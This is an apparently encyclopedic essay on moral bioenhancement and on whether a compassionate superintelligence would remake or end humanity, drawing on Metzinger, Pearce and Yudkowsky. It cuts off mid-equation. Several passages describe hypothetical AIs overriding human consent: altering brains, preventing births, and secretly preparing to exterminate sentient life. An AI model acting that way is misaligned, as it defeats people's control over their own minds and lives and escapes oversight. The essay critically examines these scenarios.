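# Whether a benevolent superintelligence would reshape human nature through moral enhancement

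## Moral enhancement and the case made for it

Moral enhancement is the attempt to give people morally better motives. Parents and teachers have always tried to do this, mostly by instruction and example. Since 2008 philosophers have debated whether drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change could help, an approach they call moral bioenhancement.

The debate also bears on a hypothetical artificial intelligence that is far more capable than any human and cares about everyone's welfare. Suppose it foresaw one man beating another to death outside a bar next Saturday. It could warn the victim or alert the police, but it could also act on the attacker's brain beforehand, weakening his rage so that he went home instead. If that worked for him, it would work for many other people, and a machine bent on preventing suffering would have some reason to alter them too. Whether it would do so depends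 on how it would reason, and even a confident prediction would not settle the ethical question of whether it should.

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought. It is benevolent if it aims at the good of others, on some account of what that good is. Two benevolent machines might treat the same person quite differently if one identified people's good with pleasure and the other with their getting what they want. A machine can be benevolent in this sense even if its account of the good is wrong or nobody has asked for its help.

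### What counts as a moral enhancement

*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014), a review of 85 publications, traces the academic debate to two papers in a 2008 issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. In one of them, *Moral Enhancement*, Thomas Douglas (2008) writes that a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that one may reasonably expect to give her "morally better future motives, taken in sum" than she would otherwise have had. He defines a motive as a mental or neural state or process that will cause a person to act unless other motives oppose it.

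In this definition, "taken in sum" means that a treatment may make one motive worse as long as the whole set improves. Because the definition refers to reasonable expectation, people can use evidence to identify an enhancement in advance, even though a particular treatment may then disappoint. The definition doesn't require a biological intervention, so a course of self-education can qualify.

Douglas was responding to the common argument that human enhancement helps the enhanced at other people's expense, as when a candidate with an improved memory takes a job that someone else would have got. This objection has little force against improving people's motives, because better motives tend to benefit everybody else.

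Philosophers disagree about which motives are good. Some prize sympathy and others correct reasoning, and the motives that suit a parent may not suit a judge. Douglas therefore focuses on emotions that do damage on any plausible view, which he calls counter-moral emotions. His examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse towards violent aggression. Either can suppress sympathy or bias someone who is trying to reason fairly. But if one person attacks another in the street, a bystander's aggressive impulse may be exactly what is needed, so Douglas claims only that weakening some emotions would, in some circumstances, be an enhancement.

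On this definition, preventing a bad act does not by itself count as moral enhancement. A locked door can prevent an assault without making the would-be attacker any less vicious. But other authors do count better conduct as moral enhancement, and Specker and colleagues found proposals in the literature aimed at behaviour, willpower and moral insight.

Improving moral reasoning is different from improving motives, because someone can become better at working out what is right without becoming more inclined to do it. John Harris, a bioethicist at Manchester and a persistent critic of moral bioenhancement, still favours reasoning. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, points out that racism usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct, and holds that upbringing, education and general cognitive enhancement are the only reliable methods available. Nicholas Agar, whom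 Specker and colleagues quote, doubts that people lack insight, because nobody needs superior moral vision to see that poverty and terrorism are bad. Much of the later argument depends on this disagreement, which is partly empirical. Better reasoning will cure most wrongdoing if ignorance causes it, but if people mostly know better and do wrong anyway, something has to act on their motives.

A person's motives can improve even if the person did not seek the change. Douglas describes a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally for racist reasons, is sickened by his fellow protesters and impressed by the Jewish onlookers, and leaves with far less hatred. His motives are better afterwards, although he did not aim to improve them.

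In the case Douglas defends, a man named Smith would otherwise have some bad motives, and he can take a pill that dampens the emotions behind them. The pill has no side effects, and Smith decides freely and for the best possible reasons. Douglas does not defend making such a change in someone else, which is a separate matter. A superintelligence might be better than any doctor at avoiding side effects. But if it acted on people without asking them, it would violate the condition of free choice, and Douglas's argument would not apply.

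### The argument from catastrophe

In the other 2008 paper, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued, more alarmingly, that humanity may need moral enhancement to survive. They restated the argument in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), which replied to Harris, and then at book length.

For most of their history, humans lived in groups of at most about a hundred and fifty people, with tools that affected only the land around them. *Moral Enhancement*, a 2012 magazine article by Savulescu and Persson drawn from the book, argues that human moral psychology evolved for that life and still fits it. People care about a few individuals who are close to them or like them, discount the distant future and mistrust strangers. They feel guilty about harm they cause single-handedly, but much less guilty about harm to which they contribute a small share. These dispositions worked tolerably well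 in small communities. The evolutionary explanation is a hypothesis, as Savulescu and Persson acknowledge, but the argument depends little on it because the biases themselves are familiar.

Technology has multiplied the harm one person can do. In the mid-twentieth century, a few states acquired the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect many more people, perhaps millions, to acquire such power during this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, cyberterrorism or artificial intelligence, which they treat here as another weapon.

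Harris objected most strongly to the next premise, that it is easier to harm than to benefit to the same extent. Persson and Savulescu defend it by noting that most people with a car and a crowded street nearby could kill several pedestrians on any given day. Hardly anyone gets a daily chance to save as many, because a rescue requires that people already be in danger and that the rescuer be in the right place. A life also depends on countless conditions holding at once. A killer can take away all the good in the victim's future by removing any one of them, while a rescuer secures only one condition on one occasion, and the rest must continue to hold. *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024) adds that death is irreversible, whereas a good tends to fade unless someone keeps working to sustain it.

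Harris answered with the examples of Jasper Schuringa, the passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight carrying 290 people, and the eradication of smallpox. Persson and Savulescu replied that chances like Schuringa's are exceedingly rare, and that the smallpox campaign took ten years and had to cover every country. Their argument about individual opportunities is stronger than his. But their conclusion depends on a claim about whole societies, that attackers with new tools will outpace defenders, and one of their own observations counts against it. Laws and security measures, they note, discourage pilots, doctors and chefs from abusing their power over hundreds of lives, and these measures work without changing anyone's motives.

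Persson and Savulescu define ultimate harm, the worst outcome, as making worthwhile life on this planet forever impossible. It is worse than the death of everyone now living because it also prevents the worthwhile lives that would have followed. No human can do anything equally good. Someone who kills the owner of a doomsday machine, for example, saves the world only until another such owner or an asteroid threatens it. The concept depends on the assumption, which Persson and Savulescu state openly, that life is normally better than non-existence.

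Ultimate harm could come from neglect as well as malice. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) lists nuclear and biological weapons alongside climate change and antibiotic resistance, two problems it links to people's unwillingness to change their behaviour. Savulescu and Persson compare climate change to overgrazing by herdsmen who share a pasture. No herdsman gains by cutting his own grazing unless he trusts enough of the others to cut theirs, and this trust weakens as the group grows from a village to billions of polluters.

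They do not expect democracy to make up for this, and they reverse a well-known theorem in its favour. If each voter is slightly more likely than not to choose correctly, a large electorate will almost certainly choose correctly. With 10,001 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a shared bias towards the near future lowers each voter's accuracy to 49%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. The mathematics is sound, but the theorem cannot show whether voters are in fact worse than a coin toss on climate policy.

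That leaves moral education, but Persson and Savulescu judge that morals have improved little compared with technology in the more than two thousand years since Buddha, Confucius and Socrates taught. They argue that knowing what is good isn't enough, because a person must also want it strongly enough to overcome selfishness and hostility to outsiders. Harris thinks they underrate moral progress, since education, law and public disapproval have sharply reduced racism within a century. Persson and Savulescu reply that in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s, hatred that many had thought dormant turned into mass killing.

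Persson and Savulescu also cite Steven Pinker's figure that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, at the death rate typical of tribal societies. This supports Harris more than it supports them, because it means something other than biomedicine has already made people much less violent. They reply that a low rate of violence is no longer enough once a single outbreak could kill everyone.

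Persson and Savulescu conclude that people should look for biomedical means of moral improvement and use them alongside education. The main targets would be altruism and the sense of justice, which they believe have a biological basis, partly because identical twins resemble each other in these traits. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they maintain that no philosophical or moral objection rules out such enhancement in principle. Harris disputes this on grounds of freedom. Persson and Savulescu are much more guarded about practice, conceding that the techniques may come too late or never, or may work no better than traditional methods.

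### Why they wanted it to be compulsory

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that moral enhancement, if anyone makes it safe and effective, should be compulsory. Some arithmetic shows what pushed them that way. The numbers are illustrative and come from no study. Suppose that 8,000 people each have the means to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any one year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

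1 − (1 − 0.00001)^8000 ≈ 7.7%.

Each of these people is extremely unlikely to do harm, yet their combined risk over ten years exceeds 55%. A treatment that made half of them harmless would lower the yearly risk to about 3.9% and the ten-year risk to 33%. It would have to make about 7,900 of the 8,000 harmless to bring the yearly risk below 0.1%.

The assumption that everyone is equally dangerous is also the most favorable one for a voluntary scheme. Suppose instead that eight people each have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and the other 7,992 have none. The yearly risk is again 7.7%. If all 7,992 volunteer for treatment and the eight decline, the scheme achieves nothing. People who want to keep the option of mass murder are unlikely to volunteer.

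Partial enhancement has another possible drawback, which is that one person's better motives can make someone else behave worse. Douglas gives the example of two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who have agreed on a quota. Jim is self-interested and can tell whether Jack is good or bad. If Jack is bad and will overfish, Jim gets 5 by keeping to the quota and 1 by breaking it, so he keeps to it. If Jack is good and will keep to the quota, Jim gets 10 by keeping to it too and 11 by breaking it, so he breaks it. With slightly different payoffs the effect reverses, and Douglas expects no overall increase in free-riding.

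If treatment is the chosen remedy, the catastrophe calculation supports treating nearly everyone, but it gives no reason to choose treatment over other remedies. Cutting the number of people with access to dangerous materials from 8,000 to 4,000 would also lower the yearly risk to 3.9%, without altering anyone's mind. Persson and Savulescu see almost no chance of taking destructive power back from those who have it, but others may not share that judgement about politics and technology.

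Another objection, from Harris, is that even universal treatment would only reduce malevolence, and a single person could still cause the catastrophe the proposal is meant to prevent. In the example, a treatment that halved everybody's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would still leave a 3.9% chance of catastrophe. Following the astronomer Martin Rees, he adds that disaster may come from incompetence, which kinder motives would not fix. Persson and Savulescu accept the point about incompetence and say they regard moral enhancement as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

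The argument is in some tension with Douglas's definition. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, describes a distinction that the 2008 paper had not brought out, between an enhancement that ensures moral improvement and one that makes people more motivated to be moral. Better motives only make a terrible act less likely. Someone who cannot tolerate any remaining chance of ultimate harm will want the act ruled out altogether, and will be drawn towards something like the God Machine, an imaginary computer that Savulescu and Persson later proposed as a way to prevent grave wrongdoing.

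### Fenton's objection

In the 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu also warned about cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or genetic change to improve memory and learning. They argued that cleverer people would speed up science, and that faster science would give the malevolent few better weapons. In their view, scientific progress would be in one respect a change for the worse until effective moral enhancement arrived.

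Elizabeth Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, found it hard not to read this as advice to slow science down. Slowing science would be self-defeating, because it would delay the remedy along with the danger. As the 2008 paper acknowledged, making people more altruistic by biological means requires much more research.

She also thought that Persson and Savulescu had misjudged the stakes. They had compared faster science to a lottery that it would be "almost crazy" to enter, with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. The comparison assumes that life is already good and that science can improve it only slightly. Fenton replied that the possible gain is large for people who live with disease, disability or failed harvests. She argued that refusing to enhance also risks catastrophe, because enhanced scientists might be the only ones who could find a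 way out of climate change in time.

Persson and Savulescu have maintained that even a slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. When Harris also objected that their position was self-defeating, they replied that they never proposed to put science on hold. Since they think it is urgent to find the means of moral enhancement, it would be incoherent for them to block research that might supply it. They want science to continue, aided by cognitive enhancement, with some of the research directed at moral bioenhancement.

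This means they don't contradict themselves, but their argument now depends on timing. By their own account, the research that might produce a safe way of improving motives would also keep producing more effective weapons, and they offer no evidence about which will come first. Funding moral enhancement improves the odds by an unknown amount.

Savulescu and Persson acknowledge a related difficulty, which they call the bootstrapping problem. The people who would have to develop and select the enhancements are the same people who need them. They reply that the situation is desperate enough to justify looking into moral enhancement anyway. The problem would take a different form with a benevolent superintelligence, which would not need moral enhancement itself, although the people who built it would.

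## How compassion could lead a superintelligence to change people

A benevolent machine will get its first values from the people who build it. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the German philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger (2017) asks where those values might lead once the machine, reasoning far better than its makers, has thought them through. He suggests that it might decide, out of compassion, that there should be no more people.

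His thought experiment begins with a superintelligence whose makers accept it as their superior in moral reasoning as well as in science. It respects their interests and gives them political advice. It also studies their minds and behaviour, with more data than any scientific community could handle, and notices things about their lives that they have missed. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

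1. Sentient creatures suffer, or fail to get what they want, far more often than they realise. Almost none of them achieves even a neutral balance over a lifetime.
2. They cannot see this, because evolution has built self-deception into their nervous systems, along with an overriding drive to stay alive.
3. Suffering is not simply the reverse of joy, and preventing it matters more than adding to happiness.
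4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
5. It is therefore in the interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth never to exist.

The machine then "decides to act benevolently". Anti-natalists, who hold that having children is wrong because it adds to the world's suffering, do not generally want to kill anyone. A machine that agreed with them would try to get people to stop having children, so that humanity came to a peaceful end.

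Metzinger claims only that one can describe, without contradiction, a machine that is rational, altruistic and anti-natalist. He does not predict that this will happen or give it a probability. Nothing in the scenario malfunctions, unlike in the more familiar worry about a machine with the wrong goals. If the conclusion is wrong, one of the premises must be wrong.

### Is life as bad as the machine finds?

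*Suffering* (Metzinger, 2016) describes some small pilot studies that bear on the first premise. For seven days, a server texted a group of advanced philosophy students at ten random moments a day. The students had to imagine an afterlife made up entirely of replayed moments from this life, and decide whether they would include the moment just before the phone vibrated. Each student accepted between 0 and 36 moments, with an average of 11.8, or almost 31% of the sample. A second study dropped the afterlife and asked only whether the student would like to relive the moment, and the figure was a little over 28%.

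Metzinger does not regard these numbers as significant, and he notes that philosophy students are not a representative group. The data are also incomplete. Ten signals a day for a week make 70, and 11.8 is 17% of 70, so the 31% makes sense only if the average student rated about 38 moments and missed the rest. People may be especially likely to ignore their phones when they are enjoying themselves.

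A bigger problem is that the question may not measure suffering. Someone who would not want to relive ten minutes at a bus stop did not necessarily suffer there, and a person with a thoroughly pleasant life might still not want to relive most of it for eternity. Several students made similar objections, saying that most of their moments were neutral or that only the peaks mattered. Metzinger treats such answers as attempts to explain the result away, and he suspects that people often say "neutral" when they are mildly frustrated and have become resigned to it. He may be right about some people, but if a researcher reads every report of contentment as self-deception, no report can count against the theory.

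A superintelligence might not have to rely on reports, since it could perhaps measure suffering in the brain, but no one knows what it would find. Metzinger himself allows that the first premise could be false.

### Existence bias

Metzinger calls the drive in the second premise "existence bias", the tendency to do almost anything to prolong one's own existence, even when doing so is irrational. Natural selection favours creatures that cling to life whether or not they enjoy it. People would therefore feel that life was worth living even if it wasn't, so the feeling is poor evidence that it is.

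This argument is fair up to a point, but even if people's reports that their lives are good are unreliable, the machine would still need independent evidence that their lives are bad.

The argument also casts doubt on the premise about suffering. In *Suffering*, Metzinger stresses that pain feels urgent because the urgency drives organisms forward. If an evolutionary origin discredits the wish to live, it should also discredit some of pain's urgency. A defender could answer that pain is bad to feel whatever its origin, whereas a drive to survive can operate in someone whose every moment is miserable. This answer works well for agony but less well for boredom and vague worry, which on Metzinger's account make up most human suffering.

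The machine is supposed to respect human values, yet it treats the wish for happiness as a value and the wish to go on living as a "bias", a kind of error. Metzinger does not think moral facts could justify this, because he holds that normative sentences are neither true nor false. His machine only looks for the most consistent version of what people already care about. Suppose a woman knows how much she and her children are likely to suffer, and still wants to live and to have them. She is not ignorant of any moral fact, so the machine can accuse her only of inconsistency, which she could resolve by giving suffering less priority. Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, describes the machine as an aid to ethical deliberation, but there is further dispute about whose values such an aid should start from.

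### From preventing pain to preventing people

The third premise has a good deal of common sense behind it. Suffering brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control, while happy people seldom feel an urgent need to be happier. Most people agree that it matters more to help someone in pain than to please someone who is already content. In *Suffering*, though, Metzinger assumes the priority of suffering without arguing for it, for lack of space. A doctor can use the common intuition to decide whom to treat first, but it does not imply that avoiding a toothache would justify preventing the whole life in which it occurs.

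It is odd to say that not existing is in somebody's interest, because a person who doesn't exist neither suffers nor enjoys anything. Anti-natalists usually answer that the absence of suffering is good even when there is no one to appreciate it. The machine could adopt that view, but it would then be relying on another moral premise, which it could not derive from any amount of data about brains.

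### Scenario 2

Metzinger also describes an alternative, which he calls Scenario 2. If people suffer because of how their brains work, changing their brains could make the first premise false. People might do this themselves through meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology, or the superintelligence might do it for them by altering the brain's functional architecture until a typical life had a positive balance. It might even lead people beyond the opposition of pleasure and pain, into a "selfless form of choiceless awareness".

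*Suffering* suggests what the machine might alter. Metzinger proposes four necessary conditions for suffering. A creature must be conscious and have a conscious model of itself. That model must include a state the creature wants to end. The creature must also be unable to experience the model as a model, so it cannot step back from the pain. On this account, suffering stops if any condition fails, and Metzinger derives six ways to make that happen.

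| What changes | What remains |
|---|---|
| Sentient beings cease to exist | Nobody |
| Consciousness ends | Bodies that may act as before but feel nothing |
| Self-consciousness ends | Experiences that do not seem to belong to anyone |
| Preferences end | A person who accepts whatever happens |
| Identification with the self-model ends | Cravings that the organism registers but does not experience as its own |
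| Identification shifts from the self to consciousness as a whole | Experience without an individual point of view |

The last four changes have precedents in contemplative traditions, and some people meditate for years to achieve them. Others would see little difference between losing their self and dying. A milder version of Scenario 2 would leave the self and its preferences in place but make people less anxious and less prone to despair. This could turn a negative balance into a positive one, even though some suffering would remain.

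On Douglas's definition, a moral enhancement gives a person better motives, so whether any of these changes would qualify depends on the motives they leave people with. *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* (Metzinger, 2017), a German version of the essay, describes the end state as a pure, compassionate awareness without an ego. People in that state would no longer put themselves first, which seems like a moral improvement, but someone with no preferences would not want to help anyone either. Removing all of a person's motives would not meet Douglas's definition.

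Removing suffering could also make people less capable. Metzinger (2015), in *What If They Need To Suffer?*, attributes the efficiency of human thinking to how much people suffer. If he is right, a population without suffering might lose much of its drive to produce science and art, and perhaps even to look after itself. The machine could do that work instead, but people would then depend on it for these things as well as for their moods.

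### What decides between the two scenarios

The choice depends partly on how heavily suffering weighs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an ordinary life contains 60 units of joy and 40 of suffering. If the machine weighs them equally, the balance is

60 − 40 = 20,

and it has no reason to prevent such lives. If each unit of suffering counts double, the balance becomes

60 − (2 × 40) = −20,

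and it would be better, by this measure, for the person never to exist. Now suppose the machine can alter the brain. Once it removes more than a quarter of the suffering, the balance is positive again and Scenario 2 becomes an option. But if no amount of joy can make up for any suffering, removing a quarter or even nine-tenths isn't enough. Only a life with no suffering in it at all would be acceptable. Metzinger leaves open whether his machine would give suffering this absolute priority or merely a relative one.

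Whether the machine alters people or prevents births also depends on how good its tools are. Altering a brain may fail or have side effects, whereas a child who is never conceived cannot suffer. A cautious machine with crude tools would therefore lean towards preventing births, but would have less reason to if its tools were excellent.

Metzinger also writes that even if all 7.3 billion people then alive became vegan Buddhas, vast numbers of wild animals would still suffer around them, and probably not even a superintelligence could free these animals. This limits what Scenario 2 can achieve, but it does not favour the original scenario, because ending human births would not help wild animals either unless the machine also stopped them from breeding.

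The two scenarios can overlap. Ending births would not help people who are already alive, many of whom will go on suffering for decades. A superintelligence that chose to prevent future births would still have a reason to alter living people, so even the anti-natalist version of the argument leads to changing human nature for at least one generation.

### Why people would fight both

Metzinger expects humanity to declare war at once on a compassionate anti-natalist machine, however good its arguments, because existence bias would prevent most people from accepting them. He thinks people would probably fight Scenario 2 as well. He says little about why, but his theory suggests that the brain, which constantly protects its model of the self, would react to a machine's offer to dissolve the self as it would to a threat to destroy it.

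People could also have better reasons for resisting. They might doubt the machine's evidence or its moral premises, and the grounds above would justify those doubts. Metzinger's explanation makes it too easy to dismiss all opposition as a symptom.

The German essay adds that the machine would know about the risk of war in advance. Metzinger does not say what it would do with this knowledge. A war would cause enormous suffering, so a compassionate machine would try to avoid one. It could give up its plan, spend years on gentle persuasion, or act in secret. It could also begin by weakening the existence bias itself, after which people might no longer object to the rest of the plan. In *Suffering*, Metzinger imagines a version of the secret option, in which artificial intelligences quietly prepare to exterminate every sentient creature on purely ethical grounds.

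### Pearce's route: understanding as compassion

Metzinger's machine is benevolent because people designed it to be. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, argues that a sufficiently complete intelligence would be benevolent even if no one designed it to be. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, he starts by objecting that IQ tests ignore the ability to understand other minds. He considers this a serious omission because, in his view, another creature's pain is an objective feature of the world, so a mind that cannot represent it misses something real. His "full-spectrum superintelligence" would represent the subjective experience of minds as fully as their formal properties.

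Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone touch another person feel the touch on their own body. He argues that you cannot wantonly hurt others if you feel their pain as your own. Human sympathy is narrow because evolution rewarded creatures that put themselves first. A superintelligence without that limitation would take every creature's point of view into account.

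Compassion would not make a superintelligence especially friendly to humans. Pearce doubts that such a mind would want to keep "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" on the planet. He seems to have in mind changing humans more than killing them. In his slides *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, he points out that adults aim to replace babies with adults through education, and nobody calls them baby-killers. More advanced beings might "uplift" humans in a similar way.

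Metzinger's machine pities people for their suffering, while Pearce's would also care about the suffering they inflict, particularly on the animals they eat, which gives it a more direct reason for moral enhancement. The comparison with babies is imperfect, because a baby has no settled plans for adults to override and will normally grow up anyway, whereas a human adult has projects, attachments and an opinion about whether to become something else. The slides also raise the possibility that a "hug" from a benevolent machine with utilitarian ethics might convert people into utilitronium, matter arranged to produce as much well-being as possible. The machine's ability to feel everyone's pain would not by itself prevent this, since the conversion need not hurt.

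G. Gordon Worley III objected in 2019 that Pearce's argument assumes a superintelligence would understand others the way humans do. Humans, he said, model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves, which is why someone else's pain can be painful. A machine might instead predict exactly what a torture victim would do and say, and which nerves would fire, without feeling anything.

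The host of the website replied that an unfeeling machine might well take over the world but would not count as full-spectrum, because it would not understand every subjective point of view. This reply makes it true by definition that a full-spectrum intelligence feels what others feel, but we learn nothing about whether anyone will build one. Pearce accepts that an unfeeling machine is also a risk, and describes one that might fill the universe with bliss or misery without any insight into what it was doing.

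A machine that felt other people's pain might still not care about them. Someone who shares a stranger's toothache wants the pain to stop, but can stop feeling it by breaking the connection instead of helping the stranger. Pearce's argument that shared pain would lead the machine to help therefore assumes that it would also want to keep understanding others even when this hurts.

Worley's objection fits a more general view that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A chess program, for example, can use a deeper search to lose faster as easily as to win. Pearce concedes that benevolence and intelligence look independent at first sight and that a malevolent God is not obviously incoherent. His reply depends on the broad definition of intelligence and does not refute the thesis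 without it.

The orthogonality thesis allows for a benevolent superintelligence, but it implies that the benevolence has to come from something other than intelligence, such as the machine's makers. It is also compatible with Metzinger's story, because his machine draws its conclusions from values that people gave it. Most importantly here, the thesis implies that greater intelligence would not by itself broaden a machine's benevolence if it were too narrow. If a machine's only goal were to minimise suffering, greater intelligence would help it understand that people also care about their work, their families and their independence, but would not make it care about those things or see ignoring them as a mistake.

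### A worked case: the Super Happy People

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) to illustrate some points about the nature of ethics. Its most powerful characters are aliens, but they face the same choice a compassionate superintelligence would, and Yudkowsky works out their reasoning in detail.

A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters believe the highest moral act is to eat most of their own children, who are conscious and take days to die. The Super Happy People have abolished pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble among themselves. They also feel what others feel, so the suffering of the humans and the Babyeaters hurts them.

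The humans are horrified by the Babyeaters, and their best plan includes compulsory moral enhancement of the Babyeaters' children, who would be altered to grow up without the wish to eat their young. The humans soon notice that the Super Happy People could propose similar treatment for them.

The Super Happy People propose a fair-minded deal in which all three species would change. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble. In exchange, the Super Happy People would learn to enjoy more complex pleasures, make art that humans like and acquire a sense of humour. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young become conscious, and the other two species would adopt the same custom to compensate them. The human captain tells his officers that the aliens have offered humans more than humans had planned to offer the Babyeaters.

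He had earlier protested to the alien envoy that humans chose to live as they do. She replied that this choice matters less under her people's values than under his, and that human children do not share their parents' theories about the value of pain and only want it to stop. The point about children is her best argument because it does not require overruling anyone's considered view. However, a child who wants a broken finger to stop hurting has not asked to become an adult who can never feel pain.

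Readers of the story found weaknesses in her position. One, commenting on the third chapter, *The Super Happy People*, noticed that her species keeps its own painful sympathy because removing it would complicate a faculty it values. Humans could defend their pain in a similar way, since they do not know how to remove it without disturbing other things they care about. The same reader thought her bafflement at human reluctance was a reason not to let her people alter anyone. In their first message, the aliens had already assumed that humans enjoy childbirth, because they enjoy it themselves. Sharing another creature's feelings is evidently less reliable than Pearce's argument requires, at least when the sharer interprets those feelings through its own.

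Another reader, discussing *Three Worlds Decide*, suggested a compromise in which pain would be off by default but people could switch it on. This would answer the point about children and let adults decide for themselves, but the aliens would have to tolerate whatever pain adults chose.

In his essay *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky considers the argument that a world without pain would contain no stories worth reading, and that nobody would want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about. He also observes that people plainly don't want the lives that most stories depict. The argument may be a reason to keep some difficulty and disappointment, but it is hardly a reason to keep pains like toothache.

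The aliens' offer is fairer because they are willing to change themselves too, but accepting it still isn't voluntary. They intend to use force on the Babyeaters, and they expect humans to agree partly because humans are too weak to refuse. In one of Yudkowsky's two endings, the humans submit. A quarter of the ship's crew and many people on Earth kill themselves before the change, and the captain lives happily after it. In the other, the humans destroy a star system with fifteen billion inhabitants to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity.

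The novel's plot matches Metzinger's expectation that people would resist even a benign alteration, but fiction is not evidence of what people would do. The captain's happiness is also weak evidence that the procedure was right, because it would have made him happy either way.

### Suffering alone, or people's aims as well

If a compassionate superintelligence cares only about suffering, a person's objection to being altered matters only because the prospect distresses her, and the superintelligence can remove that distress too. It has no reason to prefer a treatment she would have chosen over one she would have refused if both leave her equally free of pain. Side effects and the danger of war might deter it, but better techniques would reduce both. It would also see no deep distinction between a cruel man who makes others suffer and a widow who suffers from grief. It would have a reason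 to change both, even though the widow's grief is part of her love for her husband.

Having the machine consider people's aims as well as their pain does not help much if it counts only whether those aims are frustrated. Metzinger's machine already does this, since it is meant to minimise both frustrated preferences and pain. It could keep a woman from being frustrated in her wish to write a great novel either by helping her write it or by removing the wish. If only frustration matters, removing the wish is just as good and probably much easier.

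The machine would behave differently if it tried to help people achieve their aims. Taking away the novelist's ambition would then be a loss, even if she felt better afterwards. The machine could still offer Scenario 2 to anyone who wanted it, and many people would gladly give up chronic pain or depression. But it would have a reason to leave the novelist alone if she preferred her unhappy ambition to contentment.

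Other people's aims limit this protection. The man who is about to beat someone to death outside a bar has an aim, but his victim wants to live. A machine that cared about both people's aims would try to prevent the attack. It would rather call the police than alter the attacker's brain, because calling the police would leave more of his other aims intact, and it might have further reasons for restraint. If nothing else would work, it would still have a reason to intervene in his mind. This wider kind of compassion supports remaking only people who would do grave harm to others, not everyone who suffers. If the machine gives weight to what animals want, as Pearce expects, that group could include most people who eat meat.

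## How far moral motives can be changed with present means

Researchers have slightly shifted people's moral choices by giving them drugs and hormones, passing weak electric currents through their heads, and having them argue with chatbots. Nearly all the volunteers were healthy people in a laboratory or at a screen, so it is hard to tell how these techniques would affect a violent man in a real confrontation.

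### Serotonin and the aversion to harm

People with less serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, tend to be more aggressive. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) cites an analysis of 175 samples, with more than 6,500 people, that found this link but could not explain why results varied so much between studies.

A link of this kind doesn't show that raising serotonin would make anyone gentler. Molly Crockett and colleagues tested that directly in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010). Healthy volunteers, 24 of them according to NEJM Clinician, each took citalopram (an antidepressant that prolongs serotonin's action), a placebo and a drug that acts on a different brain chemical, without knowing which was which.

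The volunteers judged dilemmas such as one in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workers. In one version, flipping a switch will divert it onto a track where it kills one worker instead. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Citalopram made the volunteers more likely to condemn acts like pushing the man, but did not change their view of less personal harms like flipping the switch.

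Participants also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject offers below about 30% of the total, giving up money to punish the proposer. Participants rejected fewer unfair offers on citalopram, although they didn't think the offers were any fairer.

Neither change is obviously an improvement. Refusing to push the man leaves five people to die, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that is right. Accepting an insulting offer spares the proposer a loss, but also leaves him unpunished for making it.

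The drug may also have had a much less specific effect than making people kinder. Siegel and Crockett suggest that serotonin strengthens a basic tendency to hold back when faced with something unpleasant. They describe an experiment in which negative emotions made people more likely to say that harming one person to save many was not permissible, but also more likely to say that refraining from the harm was not permissible. A drug that acted on this tendency would make people hesitate more, whether or not hesitating was right.

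Citalopram changed the moral judgements of volunteers who scored high on an empathy questionnaire, but had almost no effect on those who scored low. This finding is fragile because the two groups together had only 24 people. If it holds, the drug may do little for callous people, which matters to anyone hoping to treat them.

People's answers to hypothetical trolley problems are also a poor guide to what they do. *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* (Martinez, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a drug changed people's choices but not their judgements. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that used real money and real electric shocks. In it, 89 people received either a single 30 mg dose of citalopram or a placebo.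 Each person then made 172 choices between a smaller sum with fewer shocks and a larger sum with more. The money always went to the person choosing, but the shocks were sometimes for that person and sometimes for an anonymous stranger. At the end, the computer carried out one of the choices, and neither the stranger nor the experimenters could find out who had chosen what.

The researchers worked out how much money people needed to accept one more shock:

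| Who gets the shock | Placebo | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| The person choosing | 35p | 60p |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p |

Over the whole experiment, people on citalopram chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves. The drug did not change their pain threshold, so they were not choosing fewer shocks because the shocks hurt more.

The model behind these prices is simple if one leaves out a term for people's special dislike of losses. The value of switching to an option with Δm more money and Δs more shocks is

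ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs,

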